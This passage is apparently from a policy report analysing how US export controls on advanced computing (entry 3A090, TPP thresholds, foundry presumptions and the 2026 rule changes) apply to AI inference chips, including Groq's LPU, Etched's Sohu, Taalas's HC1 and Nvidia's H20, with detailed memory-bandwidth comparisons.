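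However, the transistor test fits inference chips poorly. BIS wrote that a component below the limit of 30 billion transistors is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. Groq's first LPU has a TPP of 6,000, which exceeds the main arithmetic threshold, but Groq's engineers reported only 26.8 billion transistors. BIS's approximation might give a slightly different number, but it would exceed 30 billion only if Groq's process could fit more than about 41 million transistors in a square millimetre. The chip could therefore plausibly have passed the transistor test. Passing would have removed the presumption but not changed the chip's actual classification, so a foundry that knew the TPP would still have needed a licence wherever 3A090.a required one.

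The opposite error is just as possible, because SRAM takes up area and so adds to the approximate transistor count, although it performs no arithmetic. A 500-square-millimetre chip on a process that fits 100 million transistors per square millimetre has an approximate count of 50 billion. The presumption would apply to it even if most of the die were memory and its TPP were 1,000.

### The 2026 changes and a start-up's chip

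BIS changed the system twice in 2026. One change, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026. Until the new deadline, a designer can be authorised without applying if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, has no parent in China or another D:5 country, and agrees to give the foundry the information that BIS requires. After that date, it must also have applied, and its authorised status ends 180 days after the application. BIS expected the extension to lead to 20 more approved designers.

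The November 2026 rule then narrowed the other routes for designers in places to which advanced AI chips need a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the foundry's and the packager's attestations no longer help if the designer or its ultimate parent is located in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, the five countries that the rule added to the licence requirement. Only designer status remains for those companies. According to 이, the aim was to stop Chinese-backed front companies in South-East Asia from keeping each chip's transistor count below the limit and ordering AI chips from Korean or Taiwanese foundries.

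A start-up in Munich might have an inference ASIC with no HBM and a TPP of 1,500, which is too low for paragraphs a and b. If the logic die measures 500 square millimetres and the process fits 100 million transistors in each square millimetre, the approximate transistor count is 50 billion. That is above the present limit and the limits planned for 2027 and 2029. Neither attestation can help, so the start-up needs designer status to overcome the presumption.

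Germany is among the allied countries, so the start-up can be authorised while it waits for approval. In return, it has to answer questions about its ownership and business, and the foundry has to report its orders to BIS every quarter. If BIS has not approved the start-up by the end of the 180 days, the presumption returns. ArentFox Schiff read the existing note as giving authorised status to a qualifying designer that had applied within the past 180 days, and the amendment only changed a date in that note. On that reading, a start-up founded in 2027 would have its own 180 days, although BIS's April summary might suggest otherwise because it describes 31 December as the deadline for receiving applications.

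Losing the status would not stop every shipment. The November rule rescinded the worldwide licence requirement that had accompanied the original presumption, so the need for a licence again depends on the destination. A foundry in Taiwan could probably send finished chips to Munich without one. BIS also explained in its guidance on the 2023 rule that a shipment into the United States is not an export or a reexport, which helps American start-ups whose foundries are abroad. But a foundry sending wafers to a packaging plant in Malaysia would now be shipping a presumed 3A090.a item to a country on the licence list. There is still a licence exception for manufacturing, but BIS made it available for such chips only if the designer is approved or authorised, so losing the status would also rule out the exception.

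The presumption applies to foundries and packaging companies, so once the start-up has its chips back, it can classify its own exports by the chip's actual TPP and density. The burden falls while its first chips are in production, when a small company has the least room for delay because it has no other product to sell. A start-up that works with an approved designer may avoid the problem if BIS treats that partner as the designer. Broadcom, OpenAI's partner on Jalapeño, was on the original list of approved designers, as was AMD, which now owns Taalas.

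### Chinese designers

Chinese companies are also building inference chips. According to TrendForce, Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin designed the M100 for large-scale inference, and Huawei and Cambricon are releasing inference chips of their own. How far US rules apply to these chips depends mainly on who manufactures them.

The United States claims authority over many foreign-made chips, including those made outside China, through its foreign direct product rules. These rules apply when a company makes a chip with certain US technology or in a plant that depends on it. According to BIS, making advanced chips requires such technology. Morrison Foerster noted that the November 2026 rule kept the worldwide scope of the advanced computing version of these rules.

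A designer with headquarters in China cannot become approved or authorised. Before November 2026, it could still have a small chip made abroad if the foundry or an approved packager attested to the transistor count. According to 이, the new rule removes that option. A Chinese company that orders an inference chip from TSMC or Samsung on a 14-nanometre or newer process now has no listed way to overcome the presumption, even if the chip's TPP is only 32, the same as the Coral Edge TPU's. The foundry can apply for a licence, which it now needs even for chips below the arithmetic thresholds. Moving the designer to Singapore does not change this if its ultimate parent is Chinese.

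BIS also restricts particular companies through the Entity List, which names organisations that need licences for items they could otherwise receive. In October 2023 it added 13 Chinese entities involved in advanced chips, and in January 2025 it added 14 more Chinese entities and two in Singapore. The licence requirement for a listed designer can apply to chips below the 3A090 thresholds.

US export rules have much less reach when a Chinese foundry makthe chip for use in China. The chip may still fall under US law if the foundry used American tools, and in May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere risked breaking US export rules. But there is no foundry outside China to refuse the order, and BIS has little means of checking the chip's TPP or stopping its delivery. The practical limits come from controls on chipmaking equipment and on HBM. An inference chip that relies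 on SRAM or LPDDR avoids the HBM controls, but it still needs a foundry that can make it in quantity.

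## How would the test count transformer-only and single-model chips?

The rule counts a transformer-only chip like any other, and such a chip usually has a higher TPP than a GPU of the same size because TPP measures only arithmetic, not flexibility. A chip with one model's weights built in is harder to classify. At its reported speed, Taalas's HC1 would have a TPP of about 1,100 to 4,400, depending on the bit length of the numbers it multiplies, but its legal TPP depends on a peak rate that Taalas has not published.

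### Transformer-only chips

A GPU has to run programs that its designers have never seen, so it spends much of its area on fetching instructions, scheduling work, and storing data whose movements the designers could not predict. A transformer is much more regular. It repeats the same block dozens of times, and each block consists mainly of multiplications by weight matrices, plus attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. A designer who knows this sequence in advance can use one control circuit to drive a much larger array of multipliers, and use the area saved to add more of them.

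A transformer-only chip cannot run other kinds of models. Etched said in 2024 that its Sohu design could not run the recommendation models behind Instagram's ads, the protein-folding model AlphaFold 2 or the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.

In return, Etched claimed more than 500,000 tokens per second on Llama 70B. According to YesPress, a profile site that repeats the company's figures, a Sohu server had eight chips, each with a die of about 800 square millimetres. A model of that size needs about 140 billion operations per token, so if the claim refers to one such server, 500,000 tokens per second require 70,000 trillion operations per second, or 8,750 trillion per chip. With 8-bit numbers, that gives a TPP of 70,000, more than four times the H100's, and a density of about 88. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the speed, but even if Etched overstated it tenfold, the TPP would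 be 7,000, still well above the main threshold of 4,800.

Etched described a transformer-only chip in 2024, but the hardware it now ships also runs Mamba. Converge Digest reported that the first version of the silicon, made on TSMC's N4P process, worked. According to ChinaTechNews' *AI chip start-up Etched raises $700m at $21bn valuation* (2026), Etched had more than $1 billion in customer contracts by August 2026 and was promoting two technologies. One runs the chips at low voltage to fit more computing into the same power budget, and the other pools memory across a cluster.

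These reports give no peak rate, but the chip's size narrows the possibilities. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Etched*, an investor's account, describes it as "full-reticle", meaning about as large as a lithography machine can print. A die of that size is outside paragraphs a and b of entry 3A090 only if its TPP is below 2,400, less than a sixth of the H100's. A company that advertises dense computing on a recent process is very unlikely to have built a chip that slow.

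Designing a chip to run only transformers thus tends to push it further above the thresholds. That seems about right as policy, because nearly all large language models are transformers, and the chip's owner can load a new one on the day its developer releases it. The main drawback for the owner is that the chip couldn't run new models if developers switched to a different architecture.

### Building the weights into the chip

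Taalas's HC1 is inflexible in a different way, because its weights are fixed when the chip is made. In an interview for The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), Paresh Kharya, the company's vice-president of products, said the chip stores them in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents the manufacturer sets by changing the pattern of the chip's wiring. Bajic said that a single transistor stores a 4-bit weight and does the associated multiplication. He described the method as "fully digital" but would not explain further.

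The benefit is clearest in decode. At 4 bits each, 8 billion weights occupy 4 gigabytes. A conventional chip serving one user at 17,000 tokens per second would have to read all of them for every token. This takes 68 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, about nine times that of the HBM on Google's Ironwood. The HC1 doesn't need this bandwidth, because each weight is already where the chip uses it.

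The HC1's original weights are fixed, but it still has to move some data. It has SRAM for low-rank adapters and for the intermediate results that attention needs from earlier tokens. According to Bajic, users can also configure the size of the context window, which is how much text the model can take into account at once.

Manufacturing cost is the obvious objection to this approach. A factory prints each layer of a chip through a photomask, a kind of stencil, and a full set of masks is expensive. A large model needs many chips, each holding different weights. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), a research paper that proposes a similar design, estimates this cost for GPT-oss 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights. The masks would cost at least $6 billion, by its estimate, if every chip needed its own set.

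The paper proposes representing the weights in the metal wires above the transistors. This fits 15 times as many weights into the same area and lets all the chips share 60 of their 70 masks, including the ones for extreme ultraviolet lithography. The paper estimates that this design would cut mask costs by a factor of 112, to roughly $54 million. Taalas also confines the differences between models to the wiring. CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) reports that only two of more than 100 layers change from one model to the next.

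### An illustrative count for the HC1

A model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion operations per token. At 17,000 tokens per second, it needs about 272 trillion operations per second.

The inputs are reasonably reliable. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8.03 billion weights, but roughly 0.5 billion of them form a table that turns input tokens into numbers, and a chip looks these up instead of multiplying by them. Leaving them out reduces the total to 255 trillion. Attention, which the simple formula ignores, adds about 13 trillion at the text lengths in Taalas's test (roughly 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out), nearly canceling that reduction. The speed is less certain because Taalas measured it itself. The calculation also assumes that a single chip serves the user, which is plausible because one chip holds the whole model.

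The next step is to multiply by the bit length. TSMC makes the 815-square-millimetre HC1 on a 6-nanometre process with non-planar transistors, so the whole die area counts in the performance density calculation.

| Bit length | TPP at the reported speed | Density | Result if this were the legal figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,088 | 1.3 | outside both paragraphs |
| 8 | 2,176 | 2.7 | outside both paragraphs |
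| 16 | 4,352 | 5.3 | paragraph b |

The 4-bit row is almost certainly too low. The rule uses the length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied, which here are a weight and an activation (an intermediate value that the model calculates from the text). Bajic writes that the HC1 combines 3-bit and 6-bit weights but does not give the length of its activations, which are usually 8 or 16 bits long in other models.

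The rule uses the theoretical peak, but 17,000 tokens per second is the speed for one user, so none of these rows is the legal figure. A model's layers run in order, so one user's token occupies only one layer at a time. If each of Llama's 32 layers has its own circuits, the chip could in principle process 32 users' tokens at once, one in each layer. Its peak TPP at 8 bits would then be nearly 70,000. The true peak could be much lower if the layers share circuits, and Taalas has not disclosed whether they do.

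Far fewer than 32 users would be enough to change the result. At 8 bits, a peak just over 10% above the reported speed would put the HC1 in paragraph b, and a peak 2.2 times the reported speed would put it in paragraph a. At 16 bits, the same 10% increase would put it in paragraph a. The HC1 is therefore probably covered if the rule counts its fixed multiplications at all, but public figures aren't enough to confirm it.

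Larger models can widen the gap between observed and peak arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for each token, which passes through a few specialised parts of the network. Wccftech reports that Taalas achieved 12,000 tokens per second per user with R1 on 30 chips. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* describes the result as a simulation. That is more likely, because each of the 30 chips would have to hold about 22 billion weights, and the HC1 holds 8 billion. At that speed, each chip would perform only about 30 trillion operations per second on average, for a TPP of around 240 at 8 bits. Most of the circuits would be idle at any moment, and an estimate based on one user's speed would not count them.

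A foundry can use the transistor count instead of this arithmetic. The HC1 has 53 billion transistors, well above the foundry presumption's limit of 30 billion and above the higher limits planned for chips without HBM. BIS would therefore presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a unless its designer is approved or authorised. AMD completed its purchase of Taalas in November 2026. If AMD's approved status extends to Taalas's designs, the presumption does not apply, but the chip would still need to be classified.

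### Do the legal terms fit a fixed circuit?

The TPP formula counts multiply-accumulate operations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes as D = A × B + C. In a single-model chip, A is an activation, B is a fixed weight, and C is the running total. The technical notes do not specify whether B must be variable, and no known BIS guidance explains how to count multiplication by a constant.

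An exporter could argue that such a circuit does not multiply. Multiplying a binary number by four moves its digits two places to the left, which takes only wires. Multiplying by three takes one addition. A designer who knows every weight in advance can replace general multipliers with these simpler circuits. The designer can also store the answers. *Lookup-table Multiplier Using ROM/Tie-off Cells* (2025), a technical disclosure, describes a multiplier that reads its results from fixed memory cells, which several multipliers can share.

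Sharing multiplications among weights could greatly change the count. *Custom mass multiplication circuits* (Mathews, 2023) is a patent for a circuit that multiplies each incoming value by many weights simultaneously. Suppose a chip used this idea for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights of 4 bits each. The matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but each can take only 16 values. The chip could multiply each of the 4,096 activations by all 16 values, which takes 65,536 multiplications, and then add the correct product to the running total for each weight. Counting only the multiplications physically performed would give a figure 256 times smaller than counting the products added. Taalas may or may not use a method like this.

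Counting the products is the better reading. The notes refer to a multiply-accumulate "computation", which describes the result more naturally than the circuit. A GPU running a finished model also multiplies by weights that stay the same for months, and nobody suggests excluding those operations. If only conventional multipliers counted, a designer could build a very fast chip with a TPP close to zero.

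Under the narrower reading, the HC1 would still have some TPP, because attention multiplies activations by other activations, and both change with every token. At the reported speed, attention performs the 13 trillion operations per second calculated above, which gives a TPP of about 210 at 16 bits. The adapters add more, because their weights are in SRAM and users can replace them. But the total would stay below the 1,600 minimum unless the chip's peak speed was several times higher than the reported speed, so the choice between the two readings could decide whether the entry covers the chip.

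Bit length is less of a problem. Someone might argue that a weight built into the wiring is not an input and so has no bit length. The test would then use the activation's length, but the activation is normally the longer number anyway, so the argument would matter only for a chip whose activations were shorter than its weights.

The entry also requires a "digital processing unit". The HC1 probably counts as a processing unit even though it runs no program, because the entry's list of covered chips includes ASICs, in-memory processors and "text processors", and the HC1 fits all three descriptions fairly well. Bajic says the chip is fully digital, which meets the other part of the requirement. Researchers have also designed analogue chips that add up products as electrical currents inside the memory. These are harder to classify because BIS dropped its separate line for analogue units in 2023.

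An older entry on BIS's control list, 4A004, covers "neural computers", which it defines partly by their hardware's ability to adjust the weights of their connections "based on previous data". A chip with permanent weights would not meet that definition. The drafters therefore made the ability to learn a condition where they wanted one, and 3A090 has no such condition. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two entries have different histories.

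If the HC1 did fall outside 3A090, it would still come under 3A991.p, which has much lighter controls. That entry starts at 8 trillion operations per second, without multiplying by bit length. The HC1 would reach that threshold at only 500 tokens per second, if its fixed multiplications count.

The exporter makes the first calculation. According to regulatory text that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026, anyone applying for a licence for AI hardware must state its total TPP, and BIS encourages applicants to explain how they arrived at it. An exporter who thinks no licence is needed doesn't have to submit this explanation. An exporter of a single-model chip would be prudent to ask BIS for an advisory opinion before shipping.

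### What a single-model chip is worth to its holder

The holder of a single-model chip can run one model very quickly and cheaply. Bajic claims that the HC1 is nearly ten times as fast for each user as the best alternative, costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. The Kaitchup puts the cost at about $0.0075 per million tokens, compared with the $0.10 that Cerebras charged for the same model in February 2026. The first figure appears to be a cost and the second is a price, so the real advantage is probably less than thirteenfold.

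The HC1's speed advantage also depends on how many people are using the chip. CBINEWS reports Taalas's claim that the HC1 is 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, a GPU with the H100's arithmetic and faster memory. But that comparison is for a single user, where the H200 spends most of its time waiting for weights. If many simultaneous users kept its arithmetic circuits fully busy, an H200 could in theory produce about 124,000 tokens per second from the same model. Real systems produce far fewer, but a GPU's high TPP does reflect a capacity to serve many people that the single-user comparison leaves out.

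Size is a bigger limitation. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and Bajic acknowledges that shortening its weights to 3 and 6 bits reduced the quality of its answers. Taalas plans to fit about 20 billion weights on each next-generation chip. At 20 billion per chip, a model with one trillion weights would need 50 chips, although Kharya told The Next Platform that models with trillions of weights would need only a "few tens of chips". Anyone running a large model would need the complete set, because each chip contains a different part of the model.

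A single-model chip also becomes outdated when its model does. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 19 months before Taalas launched the HC1 in February 2026. Switching to a newer model means paying for new chips and waiting the two months that Taalas says it needs to make them. Kharya estimated that training a model costs 100 times as much as having Taalas make chips for it in reasonable volumes, so the chips for a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $10 million. For a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that would add little to the cost of training. A buyer who uses a free open-weight model has no training costs, and would need the chips to save more than $10 million in GPU costs before a better model comes out.

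A single-model chip requires another foundry order for every new model, which is the important difference for export control. A buyer in China who obtains a GPU today can load models released in 2028, but one who obtains an HC1 is limited to Llama 3.1 8B and needs a supplier's cooperation to get anything newer.

That makes the chip less valuable to most buyers. But an organisation that wants to translate or sort large volumes of text may be satisfied with the same model for years, and can use adapters to suit it to a particular task. An adapter is unlikely to make an 8-billion-weight model as capable as a much larger one, though for routine, high-volume work, low cost may matter more than having the latest model.

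## Why does memory bandwidth matter so much for inference?

During decode, a chip has to read the model's weights again for every token it produces, so its speed often depends on memory bandwidth rather than arithmetic performance. Nvidia's H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic performance but about 19% more memory bandwidth, and in theory it generates text slightly faster for a single user. The H100 usually does better with long prompts or hundreds of users.

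### How decode comes to wait for memory

To produce a token, a GPU loads one layer's weights from main memory, uses them, and moves on to the next layer. Its SRAM holds only tens of megabytes, so each layer's weights displace earlier ones, and the chip has to read all the weights again for the next token.

The chip also has to read the stored context. For each earlier token, it keeps two sets of numbers, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for attention. This store, the KV cache, grows with every token of the conversation.

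For a single user, mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek R1 need less data read from memory, because each token uses only a few of the model's specialised parts, or experts.

Memory bandwidth matters more when the chip performs fewer operations for each byte it reads. With 8-bit weights, it performs two operations per byte for a single user and 20 for a batch of 10.

The roofline model, which Williams and colleagues published in 2009, turns this into a speed limit. Meng and Pan (2026), in *GQLA*, use it to compare GPUs:

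Attainable operations per second = min(peak operations per second, operations per byte × memory bandwidth)

The limit on a chip's speed rises with operations per byte until it reaches the chip's peak arithmetic rate, then stays there. It reaches that peak at the chip's balance point, which is the peak arithmetic rate divided by memory bandwidth. Below that point, memory bandwidth limits the speed.

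### The H20 and the H100

*Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the H20's specifications beside those of the H800, the version of the H100 with slower links. H100 figures in *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) confirm that the two chips have the same peak arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. Nvidia later produced an H20 with more and faster memory.

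| | H20 | H20, 141 GB version | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations (trillions per second) | 296 | 296 | 1,979 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 96 | 141 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 3.35 |
| Balance point (operations per byte) | 74 | 62 | 591 |

The H20's TPP is just below 2,400, the level at which entry 3A090 begins to cover every conventional single-die chip. The 141 GB version has more memory but the same TPP.

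The H100 and H20 differ mainly in their balance points. A task with 200 operations per byte would leave two-thirds of the H100's arithmetic capacity idle but would use all of the H20's.

### A 70-billion-weight model

A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes, so it just fits on either chip. The H20 can read the weights about 57 times a second (4,000 ÷ 70) and the H100 about 48 times, which limits a single user to at most about 57 and 48 tokens per second, respectively.

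At 57 tokens per second and 140 billion operations per token, the H20 performs 8 trillion operations per second, less than 3% of its peak. The H100 reaches about 0.3% of its peak.

Adding users to a batch takes almost no extra time at first. If we ignore context, the H20 reaches its balance point at 37 users and can't exceed about 2,110 tokens per second. The H100's throughput keeps rising, passes the H20's at about 44 users, and reaches about 14,100 tokens per second at its own balance point of about 296 users. That is 6.7 times the H20's maximum, the same as the ratio of their TPPs.

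Prefill is far above both chips' balance points. With 8-bit weights, the 2,048-token prompt in the earlier Llama example takes about 4,100 operations per byte. At peak speed, the H20 processes the prompt in 0.97 seconds and the H100 in 0.14 seconds. The H20 then generates each token of the answer 3.4 milliseconds faster than the H100, so for one user it finishes first only if the answer is longer than about 240 tokens.

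Shortly before the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, IFP, a US policy institute, wrote that the chip was 20% faster than the H100 for inference. That figure almost exactly matches the H20's advantage in memory bandwidth. The claim is fair for decode with a few users, but wrong for inference in general.

### What the context adds

Users share the weights, but each has a separate context. Batching therefore does not reduce context reads, which grow in proportion to the number of users.

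Llama 3 70B stores 164 kilobytes of keys and values per token at 8 bits, so a context of 8,192 tokens takes 1.34 gigabytes. The model performs about 16 operations on each of those bytes, regardless of the number of users. That is well below either chip's balance point, so reading the context makes the overall calculation more limited by memory bandwidth.

The table below gives the theoretical ceilings in tokens per second per chip. It assumes that the operator spreads the model over enough chips to hold every user's context, and that the links between chips add no delay.

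| Users sharing the weights | H20, no context | H100, no context | H20, 8,192 tokens each | H100, 8,192 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 | 56 | 47 |
| 16 | 914 | 766 | 700 | 586 |
| 44 | 2,114 | 2,106 | 1,364 | 1,142 |
| 300 | 2,114 | 14,136 | 1,833 | 2,126 |

With this much context, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 83 users instead of 37, and the H100 overtakes it at about 144 users instead of 44. The H100's lead never exceeds 36%. Beyond about 15,000 tokens per user, the H20 never reaches its arithmetic limit, so it stays 19% ahead of the H100 with any number of users.

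The H20 also has more memory. On a single chip, the weights leave 26 gigabytes free on the H20, enough for 19 of these users, and 10 gigabytes on the H100, enough for 7. The H20 would then produce about 800 tokens per second and the H100 about 300. Real systems need some of that free memory for other things, which would affect the H100 more because it has less to spare.

### Models that suit one chip or the other

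These results depend on how the model stores its context. Llama uses grouped-query attention, in which several parts of the attention calculation share keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 use latent attention, which compresses the stored context but needs more arithmetic to use it. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), the Chinese company StepFun's report on its own model, puts DeepSeek-V3's attention at 512 operations per byte, which is nearly seven times the H20's balance point but below the H100's.

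Meng and Pan, of the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, measured the effect by running the attention calculation alone, with 128 requests and 8,192 tokens of context each. With latent attention, an H800 was 5.5 times as fast as the 141 GB H20. With grouped attention, which reads more data from memory and does less arithmetic, the H20 was 35% faster than the H800.

Meng and Pan also converted a DeepSeek model so that it could use either form. On eight H20s, the grouped form increased the whole system's output by 22–35% for the same number of requests. The converted model's average score on eight tasks was almost the same as the original's, though it became noticeably worse at predicting text. A developer with only H20s can therefore adapt a model to suit them, with some loss of quality.

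StepFun estimated how the difference affects cost, assuming that every chip ran at its theoretical limit and that an H20 rented for $0.80 an hour and an H800 for $2. With 8,000 tokens of context, a million output tokens from Qwen3-235B, which uses grouped-query attention, would cost about $0.075 on H20s and $0.143 on H800s. For DeepSeek-V3, H800s would be cheaper, at $0.068 compared with $0.164 on H20s.

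The estimate for DeepSeek-V3 may be too favorable to the H800, because it assumes enough users to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. Each token goes through only about 3.5% of the model's experts, so each time an expert's weights are read from memory, they serve far fewer users than a conventional model's weights would. By StepFun's formula, computing the expert layers would take as long as reading their weights at about 1,050 users on the H20 and about 8,400 on the H800.

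### What H20s do in practice

The newest measurements come from *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), an engineering report by LMSYS, the group behind the SGLang serving software. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, and eight 141 GB H20s ran it at up to 271 tokens per second for one user. The comparable figure for Nvidia's B300 was 384, or 1.42 times as high. At the precisions used, the B300 has 45.6 times the H20's peak arithmetic but only 1.67 times its bandwidth, so bandwidth predicted the difference in speed much better. LMSYS had tuned its software for the H20 and took the B300 figure from elsewhere, which may have narrowed the gap in speed.

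Part of the H20's speed came from speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. The main model therefore reads its weights once for several possible tokens, using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise go unused.

Guessing several tokens at a time can reduce output when the chip has no idle arithmetic capacity. Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on H20s at Ant Group, the Chinese payments company. Guessing more tokens at a time increased output from 43 to 52 tokens per second with one user per chip, but reduced it from 675 to 554 with 32 users per chip, because wrong guesses then used arithmetic capacity needed for useful work.

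The H20 is much slower than the H800 and H100 when serving many users. In Ant Group's best service setting, each H20 served 48 users and produced 714 tokens per second. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives 1,850 to 2,325 tokens per second for the H800 and 2,172 for the H100, running the same model or its close relative. The highest figures used batches of 128, which the H20 lacks the computing power to process quickly. At StepFun's rental prices, the H800 would produce only 4% to 30% more tokens per dollar than the H20.

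The gap in prefill is similar. Eight of Ant Group's H20s processed 16,500 input tokens per second, compared with 52,300 for eight H100s in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). The H100s were therefore 3.2 times as fast, although theory suggests 6.7. Counting only the multiplications by weights, the H20s used about half their peak arithmetic and the H100s about a quarter. The comparison is rough because the H100 test used prompts half as long.

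DeepSeek's latent attention is demanding for the H20, so these tests are a poor guide to other models. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen-2.5-32B, which uses grouped-query attention, on eight H20s. With 8,000 tokens of context, the chips produced 6,400 tokens per second, or 5,440 when the operator set tight limits on how long users waited for the first word. Such limits keep batches small, which matters less for a chip with little arithmetic capacity to keep busy.

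Their figure of 5,130 tokens per second at 64,000 tokens of context is harder to accept. At 16 bits, each new token would require reading 17 gigabytes of context, and the memory bandwidth of eight H20s allows fewer than 1,900 such reads a second. Either most requests had much shorter contexts or the figure is wrong.

### Splitting prefill from decode

An operator can use separate chips for the two phases. One group of chips processes the prompt and sends the resulting keys and values over a network to a second group, which generates the answer. This stops long prompts from delaying other users' answers. It also lets the operator choose a different type of chip for each phase, such as one with fast memory and weak arithmetic for decode.

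Long prompts show why this is attractive. In LMSYS's 2026 tests, 32 H20s took 43.7 seconds to process a prompt of one million tokens. The engineers used 96 GB H20s for prefill and 141 GB H20s for decode, where the chips have to keep every active user's context in memory.

*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, estimates the benefit of adding stronger chips by comparing 96 H20s with a mixture of 64 H20s and 32 H200s. Both setups serve a model with a trillion weights, with prompts averaging 27,000 tokens and answers of 1,024 tokens.

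In the cluster with only H20s, the best arrangement gave 72 of the 96 chips to prefill, the part of inference that suits them least, and 24 to decode. In the mixed cluster, the H200s handled only prompts longer than about 19,400 tokens, roughly half the total, and the H20s did everything else. Throughput rose by 54%, and the average wait for the first token fell from 4.4 seconds to 2.2.

H200s cost more than H20s, however, and at equal cost the gain was only about 15%. These results come from a mathematical model using measured speeds, not from a full test of both clusters. They also depend on how much context the chips must send. The Moonshot model stores its context compactly, and the transfers used only 13% of a 100-gigabit link between the clusters. A single group of eight H200s running MiniMax-M2.5, which stores its context less compactly, would fill about 60% of such a link with 32,000-token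 prompts.

ByteDance went further and split decode itself between two kinds of GPU. *MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs attention on H20s and the experts on L40S GPUs. Attention reads each user's own context, so it needs memory bandwidth and capacity. All users share the expert weights, so the experts need mainly arithmetic if the system gathers enough tokens from several groups of H20s.

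At the researchers' prices, an H20 offers nearly three times as much memory bandwidth per dollar as an L40S, while the L40S offers about four times as much arithmetic per dollar. The two groups of chips exchange data at every layer. To keep both busy, the system splits requests into small batches, so that the H20s work on one batch while the L40S chips process another.

In tests on three models with 132 to 317 billion weights, the mixed system produced up to 3.24 times as many tokens per dollar as vLLM, a common serving program, running on H20s, and up to 1.86 times as many as Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. Much of this gain probably came from the software, because the same design achieved up to 1.90 times TensorRT-LLM's throughput per chip on a cluster of identical older GPUs. The tests therefore show that H20s work well in a mixed system, but not how much of the gain came from mixing chips.

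Both projects paired H20s with chips that the export rules restrict. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, and the L40S, with 362 trillion 16-bit operations per second, has a TPP of about 5,800. To copy either system, a buyer who could get only H20s would need other chips to supply the arithmetic, but those chips would not need the bandwidth or memory capacity that decode requires.

### Bandwidth without DRAM

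Groq's first LPU keeps weights in SRAM instead of DRAM and reads them at 80 terabytes per second, 20 times the H20's bandwidth. The LPU's balance point is 9.4 operations per byte, so in principle serving five users at once is enough to keep its arithmetic units busy.

SRAM's drawback is its limited capacity, because an SRAM cell usually needs six transistors to store one bit, whereas a DRAM cell needs one transistor and a capacitor. An H20 has over 400 times as much memory as the first LPU.

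Storing the 70-billion-weight model at 8 bits instead of 16 halves the number of LPUs required, but the model still needs 305. Each user with 8,192 tokens of context would need about six more. A single H20 could hold the same model and the context for 19 such users, though it would serve them far more slowly.

*Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) compares a rack of Groq chips with Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, on Llama 2 7B. For one user, the Groq rack took about 3 milliseconds per token and the A100 took 12 to 14. At 16 bits, the weights alone would fill about 60 Groq chips, so the fourfold gain in speed required many times more chips.

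The speedup was also much smaller than the difference in bandwidth would suggest, because more bandwidth no longer helps much once memory is fast enough. At 80 terabytes per second, even one LPU's SRAM could supply 14 gigabytes of weights in 0.18 milliseconds. Most of the 3 milliseconds must have been spent on other things, probably including passing results between chips.

The Groq rack handled one request at a time, so the A100 produced more tokens in total once it had more than four users. With 32 users and short texts, the A100 reached 2,144 tokens per second, more than six times the rack's output. When each user had 1,600 tokens of input and 1,600 of output, the A100 had far more context to read, and its output fell to about 1.7 times the rack's.

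## What did the H20 episode show about compute-only lines?

Nvidia kept the H20 outside entry 3A090 by reducing the chip's computing performance while keeping its memory fast. Chinese companies ordered so many that in April 2025 the US government imposed a licence requirement based on memory and link speeds. It did so by letter, without changing the published entry, and reversed course about three months later. The episode is strong evidence that a TPP threshold can miss an important chip. It is much weaker evidence of what a lasting ban would have done, because Beijing soon began turning the H20 away too.

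### A chip built to the threshold

The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. That is 1.3% below 2,400, the TPP at which the chip would fall under 3A090.b.1.

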